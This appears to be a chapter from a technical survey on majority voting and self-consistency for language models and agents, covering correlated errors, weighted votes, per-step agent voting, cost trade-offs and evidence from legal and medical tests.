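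In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three tasks and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. A fourth task, RewardBench, asked which of two responses was better.

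To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli built a null model. Kohli first calculated how often each model gave each label for each correct answer, separately for items on which people agreed a lot, somewhat or little. A simulation then drew nine independent votes per item at those rates, 10,000 times.

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of nine votes | Best single model | Predicted for independent votes |
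|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote fell 7 to 22 points short of the prediction, and the best single model did about as well as the vote or better on every task. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

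Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Five models gave an effective number of 1.96 votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number almost unchanged, while asking for a chain of thought lowered it to 1.94.

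The null model measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so an item that people find easy but every model gets wrong counts as correlated error. That is reasonable, since a mixed panel is meant to avoid shared blind spots. The comparison with the best model is less fair to voting, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that model. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a company that did not know which one to trust would have gained 4.5 points on average by voting. Several of the models are also old, and newer ones may share more errors or fewer.

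### Three versions of one model

A study of city council meetings found a small gain from giving one model different inputs. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero to decide from audio whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. They compared the results with human labels for 1,761 speakers in five cities. The three versions of the classifier differed in what the model heard:

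- The first heard the speaker and five fixed examples, and was 84.7% accurate.
- The second heard examples from people who spoke at about the same time in the meeting, with labels from an earlier pass, and was 86.7% accurate.
- The third heard the speakers just before and after, with the second version's labels for them, and was 85.2% accurate.

A majority vote was 87.7% accurate, which was significantly better than the first and third versions but not significantly better than the second (p = 0.097). Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were ones that no other version made, so the vote could correct them. If the errors had been independent, a vote among versions with the same three accuracies would have been 94.3% accurate, so this result is closer to Kohli's than it first appears. Some of the overlap in errors arose because the third version used the second's labels.

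Liu and colleagues also applied a stricter rule to the same votes, labeling someone a member of the public only if the first and third versions agreed. Of those labels, 93.0% were right, compared with 89.5% under majority voting. But the stricter rule found only 65.2% of the public speakers, compared with 77.7% under majority voting.

### Weighted votes

In a weighted vote, the software adds up the samples' weights instead of counting each sample once. Suppose three samples deny a refund with a confidence of 0.55 each and two approve it with a confidence of 0.90 each. Denial wins the plain count 3–2, but approval wins the vote weighted by confidence, 1.80 to 1.65. Weighting improves on the plain count only if confident samples are more often right.

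Votes can also be weighted by past accuracy. For independent voters and two equally likely verdicts, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first voter always decides the verdict. A plain majority would be 79% accurate, compared with 90% for the first voter alone.

Weighting the votes does little to correct mistakes that the models share. In Kohli's tests, weighting each model by its past accuracy raised the vote's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each model's accuracy without known answers lowered it to 70.7%, probably because models that share errors appear to confirm one another. Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what voting would achieve if the models' errors were independent.

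Sharma and Chopra used token probabilities to give more weight to samples in which the model was more certain of each token, and gained 0.5 to 3.4 points over an unweighted vote in six comparisons. Four of these comparisons were on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, and each of those gains amounted to a single problem. Wang and colleagues had found no benefit from a similar method in 2022.

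A ranker trained on questions with known answers can choose among sampled answers by combining several signals. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses five features, including an answer's share of the votes, its length and how similar the reasoning behind it was. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the ranker did better with 18 samples than a plain vote count did with 99. Gains on mathematics were smaller, and rankers trained on trivia transferred poorly to it. A rival method that scored answers by a property of the model's internal state did worse than a plain vote count.

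Even good weighting leaves many correct answers unused. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and then voted. The vote was 74.3% accurate, but at least one model had the right answer on 84.3% of the questions. When the models split 2–1, the minority was right 25.5% of the time. A language model that read the debates and chose the winner did worse than the plain vote. A small statistical classifier did better, and of its changes that affected correctness, 81.2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers chose the classifier's threshold on the same data they used to calculate that figure, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

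A *verifier*, such as a program that tests code, judges each answer separately. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that an accepted answer's odds of being correct are its original odds multiplied by

P(accept | correct) ÷ P(accept | wrong)

If the agent is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, the verifier's acceptance raises the odds that a verdict is right from 2.33 to 7, or from 70% to 87.5%. This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. A second language model may make the same mistakes as the agent, so checking verdicts against the company's order records is usually safer.

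### Votes or more reasoning for the same money

In its Gemini 3 models, Google no longer supports the setting that returned several candidate answers to one request, so each vote needs a separate request that repeats the input. In Frohn's marking task, a call to Gemini 3 Flash had 1,030 input tokens and 50 output tokens, and the input made up 77% of the cost. Three votes would cost about half as much if Google charged for the input only once. Discounts for repeated input can offset part of the extra cost.

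Frohn's prices, from March 2026, also allow a comparison between voting, more reasoning and a better model:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning, one call | $0.27 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning, three votes | $0.81 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning, one call | $1.91 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning, three votes | $2.01 | 0.717 |
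| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning, one call | $3.88 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning, seven votes | $4.69 | 0.720 |

For about two dollars, one call to Gemini 3 Flash with more reasoning did better than three with less. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning did better than seven with less reasoning, at a lower cost. More reasoning did not help Nano, whose kappa fell from 0.750 to 0.700 at the low reasoning setting and did not exceed 0.750 at any setting.

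On harder problems, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a model should answer several times independently or keep revising one answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent samples did better on both mathematics and coding when the number of answers was the same. Models that saw their earlier answers reasoned less and tended to repeat them. Adding as much as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text did not lower accuracy, so longer input probably did not cause the gap.

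Sharma and Chopra instead gave both methods the same token budget, and revision did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts on the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% by revising and 30.0% by voting. But they limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is often too few for a hard contest problem. An independent sample may have run out of tokens before it reached an answer, while a revision could continue from the unfinished reasoning. Gu and colleagues set no such limit. An engineer should therefore give a single sample enough tokens to finish before testing whether several samples are worth the extra tokens.

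## Voting in agents that take many steps

An engineer can apply voting to every action an agent takes, only to selected decision points, or to the final results of several complete runs. Voting on every action can make even a very long task reliable if the agent's errors are random, but it doesn't help with a step the agent usually gets wrong. Voting on final results often adds little accuracy, because many errors recur in every run.

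### What each kind of vote can achieve

Suppose an agent picks the right action with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the run. It completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its runs correctly. If the software takes three independent votes on each step, a step goes wrong only when at least two votes are wrong. The accuracy of each step rises to 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997, and the agent completes 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or 97%, of its runs correctly.

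Voting on three complete runs takes the same number of model calls but achieves much less:

| Method | Model calls | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no voting | 100 | 37% |
| Three votes on every step | 300 | 97% |
| Vote on three complete runs, only one possible wrong result | 300 | 30% |
| Vote on three complete runs, every wrong result different | 300 | 45% |

(In the last row, the software picks at random if no two results match.) Voting on each step catches a mistake before later steps build on it, whereas most complete runs have already failed by the time they are put to a vote.

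The 97% figure depends mainly on errors being random, with each vote having the same small chance of being wrong at every step. Suppose the agent still averages about one mistake per 100 steps, but gets one hard step wrong 60% of the time and each of the others only 0.4% of the time. It then completes 27% of runs correctly without voting and 35% with three votes per step, but only 17% with 21 votes per step, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard step. The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for many real tasks.

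Most steps in a run may not need a vote. Suppose the agent is 99.9% accurate on 95 routine steps and 90% accurate on five difficult ones. It completes 54% of runs correctly without voting, 79% with three votes on each difficult step, and 87% with three votes on every step. Voting only on the difficult steps takes ten extra calls instead of 200 and achieves roughly three-quarters of the gain. The refund agent, for example, would vote on the verdict but not on the order lookup.

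### When two actions count as the same

To count votes on an action, the software needs a rule for when two proposed actions match. A reasonable rule is that they match if they use the same tool with equivalent arguments. For example, refunds of "$50" and "50.00" on the same order match, but refunds on different orders don't. The software can ignore a free-text field, such as the reason for the refund, if nothing later depends on it.

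*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) has a similar rule in its instructions to a model that grades agents' runs. The grader should ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens or version suffixes between tool names if the tools do the same thing, but should penalize invalid arguments. Other systems leave the matching to a language model. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested web agents that used one to group equivalent actions, such as answering "N/A" and "Not found".

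Majority voting needs a rule for deciding when two proposed actions count as the same. As with free-text answers, a rule that is too strict splits the vote among equivalent actions, while one that is too loose combines actions with different consequences, such as refunds to the customer's card and refunds in store credit. An output schema reduces both risks by limiting how the agent can express an action.

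### Separate copies and irreversible actions

When the vote is over complete runs, each run needs its own copy of the environment, because the agent takes actions along the way. A vote on a single action doesn't need these copies, since the samples are only proposals. If three runs of the refund agent shared one customer record, the first might issue a refund and the second might then deny the request because the order had already been refunded. The two verdicts would differ even if the agent always made the same decision when given the same record.

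Mehta notes that runs sharing a database are not independent if earlier runs have modified it. The HotpotQA agents avoided this problem because their tools only read from a fixed set of texts. Coding agents change files, so researchers usually give each run a fresh copy of the project in an isolated container.

A copy made partway through a run, called a *checkpoint*, also lets the software compare actions by their consequences instead of by votes. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), two continuations of a coding run start from the same conversation and files. A judge model compares what they achieved, with their labels shuffled, and must declare a tie unless one shows better progress. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tries each permitted action from a checkpoint and records whether the task succeeded, how much interaction it took and whether a critical error occurred. It then uses these results to train a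 controller that chooses actions in later runs.

The runs can work on copies of records, but a payment or an email reaches a real bank or customer. Any action that the software can't undo, including a permanent deletion, should therefore wait until after the vote. Each run can stop when it reaches such an action and propose it instead. After the count, the software should check that the real record hasn't changed since it was copied, then carry out the winning action once.

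### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for voting on every step. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

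The researchers made every move a separate task. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no other history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which were included in the next call.

The software kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. By the margin formula given earlier, if the model is right 99.9% of the time, a lead of two leaves about one wrong move in a million, so a run of this length would succeed only about 35% of the time. A lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only a slightly larger lead.

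The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move needed at least three votes, for a total of more than 3.1 million calls, and the first three votes on each move accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues had measured error rates and prices beforehand on a sample of moves and estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake.

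The software also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. About 10% of very long responses were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Format mistakes were therefore a useful sign that the model was confused. Constrained decoding would hide that sign, because it forces the model to produce a valid format even when it is confused.

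### Why the puzzle suits the method

Under the strategy, each position in the puzzle has one correct next move, which the model can find from a short text. The software can compare answers exactly, and a wrong vote affects only the vote count. Mistakes were also rare and mostly random. When the model answered the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), failures on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels were also consistent with small random errors accumulating gradually.

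A few moves were much harder than the rest. Move 10,241, for example, took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and some samples treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These samples gave two different resulting positions, so the software counted them as separate wrong answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

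Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that their method needs someone to divide a task into steps the model can usually get right. A refund agent's work is harder to divide this way. Looking up an order is a small step with a definite answer, but judging whether a customer's explanation is convincing may not be.

### One hard step can defeat the vote

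*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same voting rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. As before, the prompt gave the strategy and each call covered one move. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle in all 50 attempts with 14 pieces per block and in 96% of attempts with 16, but never with 15. Length cannot explain the failure, because the 15-piece puzzle is shorter than the 16-piece one. The 15-piece puzzle contained moves that the model usually got wrong, so taking more votes would still have selected the wrong moves.

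LEAD takes several votes on the next move and accepts it if they are unanimous. If they aren't, the model writes out the next eight moves several times, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the software counts each sequence's choice for the current move as a vote. Looking ahead can expose a mistake because a wrong move may make the later ones impossible. LEAD solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. With the older o4-mini and 12 pieces, it raised the success rate from 16% to 56%. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it.

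The hard moves mostly differed between models, so a mixed panel might do better on this puzzle than Kohli's nine models did on language tasks.

### Voting on the actions of web agents

Lee and colleagues tested voting on every action with gpt-oss-120b on web browser tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that a program checks, and runs on it took 8 to 12 steps. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, graded by a language model, and its runs averaged 17 steps. The researchers also tried a judge, a further call to the same model that chose among the proposed actions.

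| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per step | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Five votes per step | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 20 votes per step | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Five samples, judge at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Five samples, judge only after a close vote | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

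Five votes per step raised success by 3.6 points on WebArena-Lite at almost five times the cost. On Online-Mind2Web, more votes made the agent steadily worse. The researchers suspect that equivalent actions with different wording split the vote, even after the grouping. Systematic errors would also produce this decline, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

The judge did best when it decided only the close votes. In one task, it overruled a majority of nine to one, and the agent went wrong as a result. Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded in 35.0% of those where the judge overruled at least one strong majority and in 46.9% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks give the judge more chances to intervene. The results in the last row of the table are somewhat high because they use the best of several thresholds for a close vote. The average success rate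 on WebArena-Lite across all thresholds was 45.6%, still higher than voting alone achieved with any number of votes.

### Voting on final answers

Mehta tested voting on final answers with the HotpotQA runs described earlier, repeatedly drawing small sets from the ten runs on each question. The table compares returning the majority answer from three runs with answering only if all three agree.

| Model | One run | Three-run vote | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered | Consistently wrong |
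|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 9.0% |

Majority voting raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. With ten runs, Llama's gain rose to 4.4 points, but Gemini's accuracy fell slightly. Mehta's explanation is that the first steps strongly influence the rest of a run. If the agent tends to make the same early mistake, its runs agree on a wrong answer.

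Answering only when three runs agreed was much more effective for three of the four models. With Claude, one run per question gave 18.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The three-run rule gave about 7.5 and left 38 questions for a person. Leaving 38 random questions for a person would have reduced the wrong answers to about 11.4. Agreement therefore identifies answers that are more likely to be correct, though much of the reduction comes from answering fewer questions.

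Both methods are limited by the questions a model consistently gets wrong. The last column of the table shows each model's share of these questions, the 5.5–10% mentioned earlier, on which the runs followed at most two action sequences but the majority answer was wrong. A vote returns the wrong answer on these questions, so Claude could not exceed 90% even if voting corrected every other error. Requiring agreement doesn't remove them either, because the runs usually agree. Claude was consistently right on 67.5% of questions and consistently wrong on 10.0%. If it answered only those, it would be right 87% of the time, close to the 87.8% that Mehta measured. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised Claude's accuracy only to 88.4%.

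The true shares of consistently wrong questions are probably a little lower. On the hardest questions, about 30% of these "wrong" answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Gemini's small gain is harder to explain. Mehta links it to consistently wrong answers, but Gemini's share of those was no higher than Claude's or GPT-5's. By the figures in the table, Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, nearly twice its consistently wrong share, so its runs must often have reached the same wrong answer by different paths. Agreement between paths predicted accuracy better for this model, which was 86.5% accurate on questions where its ten runs followed at most two sequences. A company should test which kind of agreement predicts accuracy for its own agent.

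Agreement between runs predicted failures better than the agent's stated confidence did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, while their stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55.

### Coding agents that are wrong every time

Consistent errors are even more common in harder tasks. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each run ended with a patch, a proposed change to the code, unless the agent gave up or ran out of steps. The project's tests then checked whether the patch fixed the problem.

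| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the problem | Tasks with a wrong patch in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five of its patches were wrong, so choosing among them could not have helped. These tasks accounted for 68% of its failed runs. On most tasks, a model's runs either all succeeded or all failed, so voting could correct little.

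The wrong patches for a task also resembled one another. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agent repeatedly misreads the problem in the same way. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for this, because any two patches for the same task are likely to change the same part of the program.

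Two changes to the instructions helped little. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, and the same request barely changed Claude's. When GPT-5 was asked to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16.

Majority voting also can't select an option that few runs propose. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. The models still edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs, so a majority vote would usually have resulted in an unnecessary change.

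### Choosing by tests or a judge

The software may find a successful run by examining the results instead of counting matching ones. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* compares several ways to choose among 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Patches almost never match exactly, so the method closest to voting picks the patch whose text is most similar to the others.

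| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge that reads the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a checklist for the task | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The similarity vote gained 8 to 11 points over a random choice, far more than Mehta's votes on HotpotQA. The two Qwen models solved many tasks in only some of their runs, and the vote had 16 runs to choose from, rather than three. The judge with a checklist did best, but it relied on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists after exploring the code, and GPT-5 applied them. A company with access to those models should first test whether one of them can do the task better itself.

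The gain was smaller when the agents were already strong. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches for each task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. It chose a correct patch on 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best single model. Perfect selection would have reached 84.4%, but this is only an upper limit because it would require the benchmark's hidden tests. For this reason, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses those tests only to score results, not to select them.

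A judge can also mistake agreement among answers for evidence that they are correct. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses a judge to choose among web-research answers. The judge's instructions include the warning "Agreement alone is not proof", but it cannot browse the web to check sources.

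## When voting helps high-stakes decisions

Voting is most useful in a high-stakes decision when a model's samples often disagree, its most frequent answer is usually right, and the rule for counting votes accounts for how serious each mistake would be. Voting has produced large gains in some tests in law and medicine. But repeated samples from the strongest models mostly agree, even when they are wrong, so when samples do disagree, it is often more useful to pass the case to a person than to take a vote.

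### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes here if one kind of mistake is much worse than another, if there is little chance to correct a mistake, or if the organization has a duty to treat like cases alike. Many decisions have all three features.

In emergency triage, hospital staff decide which patients to see first. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that rating a patient as less urgent than they are can delay treatment of a life-threatening illness, while rating them as more urgent takes resources from other patients and adds to crowding. Mistakes also differ in seriousness when researchers choose which studies to include in a systematic review, a survey of all the research on a question. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* treats missing a relevant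 study as worse than including an irrelevant one.

The duty to treat like cases alike is clearest in law. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes, each with the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win. Each model sometimes named different winners when asked the identical question again, even at temperature zero. In a review of research on legal uses of language models, *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes instability on up to 50% of questions for some models.

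A vote usually makes two people with identical cases more likely to get the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong.

### Evidence from law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions checked by legal experts. On the 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

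If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence that a better way of combining the answers could have brought accuracy close to 98.4%.

The vote also beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Someone picking a model blindly would have gained about ten points on average by voting instead. But the 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini was significantly more accurate than every other model, so anyone with a similar set of test questions could do better by using Gemini alone. The vote gave equal weight to much weaker models, including two that scored below 60%.

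Voting could not have fixed some of the errors. One of the five questions that every model missed was about an official resolution that the prompt did not include. On two others, the right option was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid. Multiple-choice scores also overstate how well models handle legal questions in practice. On questions without options, no model averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

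Voting did much better in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026). Each of the nine voters was a different combination of model and prompt. Their plain majority vote was 91.9% accurate on the validation questions, compared with 84.9% for the best single combination, which already used self-consistency. On the test set, the vote was right on 77 of 82 questions (93.9%). It beat five trained methods of combining the answers, which scored 85.3–90.3%.

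A panel can beat its best member by seven points only if its voters often make different mistakes. The Colombian panel had more voters, but its voters' errors overlapped heavily and many of them were weak. An organization can use past cases to check how accurate each voter is and how much their errors overlap before it pays for a panel.

Voting over repeated samples from one model added little on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared one sample with a vote over five on an official test of 77 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing, and Claude Opus 4 gained two questions. All five samples agreed on 92–97% of questions, depending on the model. The frontier models got few questions wrong, and when they did, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

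On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong. This raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which is not practically meaningful by the paper's standard. The gain could still matter to a company that makes thousands of high-stakes decisions, if taking five samples costs much less than a mistake.

### Evidence from medicine

The largest gain from voting comes from a study of small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models and their medical versions, called MedGemma. They compared the answer from one chain of thought with the majority vote of five, using MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 biomedical questions, and an exam of 655 questions from Israeli tests for specialist doctors.

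| Model | MIRAGE, one chain | MIRAGE, five votes | Exam, one chain | Exam, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 61.7% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 61.2% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 46.6% | 49.2% | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.2% | 41.7% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.7% | 27.3% | 21.5% | 31.2% |

MedGemma 27B gained 15 points on MIRAGE, but most of the other differences were small. The smallest model's gain on the exam only took it from slightly below random guessing to slightly above. The single chains used a temperature of 0.2 and the votes used 0.7, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. No model reached the exam's 65% pass mark, while practicing physicians had median scores of 70–80%, depending on the specialty.

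These models were much less consistent than those in the LSAT study, so there was far more random error for a vote to remove. Even when the majority answer was right, the five samples contained 2.25 different options on average.

When the researchers forced a single chain to continue for about 1,000 tokens, it used about as much output as the five votes and did better on MIRAGE, raising MedGemma 27B to 80.1%. The order reversed on another test, in which the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer. There the long chain scored 70.1%, five votes 75.2% and one ordinary chain 77.4%. Given good evidence, the model sometimes reasoned from a right answer to a wrong one. For a decision based on a clear record, a short chain may therefore be the most accurate method as well as the one that uses the least output.

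Voting helped one of four models in a test of medical images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the models 94 diagnostic cases with five options each and sampled every case 20 times.

| Model | First answer | Ten votes | Twenty votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
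| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 45.7% | 46.8% |

Only Claude's improvement, of six cases, was statistically significant. Even with 20 votes, Claude was 19 points less accurate than a single answer from Gemini, so switching to Gemini would have helped far more than voting.

Voting seems to have more potential to help in triage. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, five AI systems each classified 3,831 referrals to eye specialists three times. GPT-4o put 72% of the referrals in the same category every time and was right 69.9% of the time on average. The other 28% could have been classified differently by chance. The study didn't test voting, but a vote over the same three runs could have changed the classification of only those referrals.

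### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Many systems treat agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples. As part of a university course, 53 people put questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, the science and mathematics tests described earlier, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.

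In every condition, majority answers were more likely to be correct when more samples agreed, but the link was weak. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In the table of GPQA results, "strong agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Majority answers that were right | Questions with strong agreement | Right when agreement was strong |
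|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was the largest and most consistent model. Its samples agreed strongly on 77% of entries, but 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, its samples agreed on a wrong answer for every person who tested it, even though each person wrote their own prompt.

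GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and does not reason before it answers unless asked to. Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed strongly on 88% of the questions, and its answers were wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but it was wrong on only 20% of the questions where its samples agreed strongly. These error rates are surprisingly high for such recent models, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers in the key. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

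Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested a simple explanation for why wrong answers agree, using Ding's data and five open-weight models. They assumed that a model has fixed preferences among the answers to each question and that every sample is an independent draw from them. These assumptions reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers for the open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, the same assumptions reproduced 81–93% of it on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore has the same cause as in the earlier example of easy and hard refund requests.

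Some of that preference is for an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority vote picked the same answer in every order on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. An engineer should therefore list the permitted verdicts in a different order for each vote, because otherwise a model that favors one position can appear confident in a verdict.

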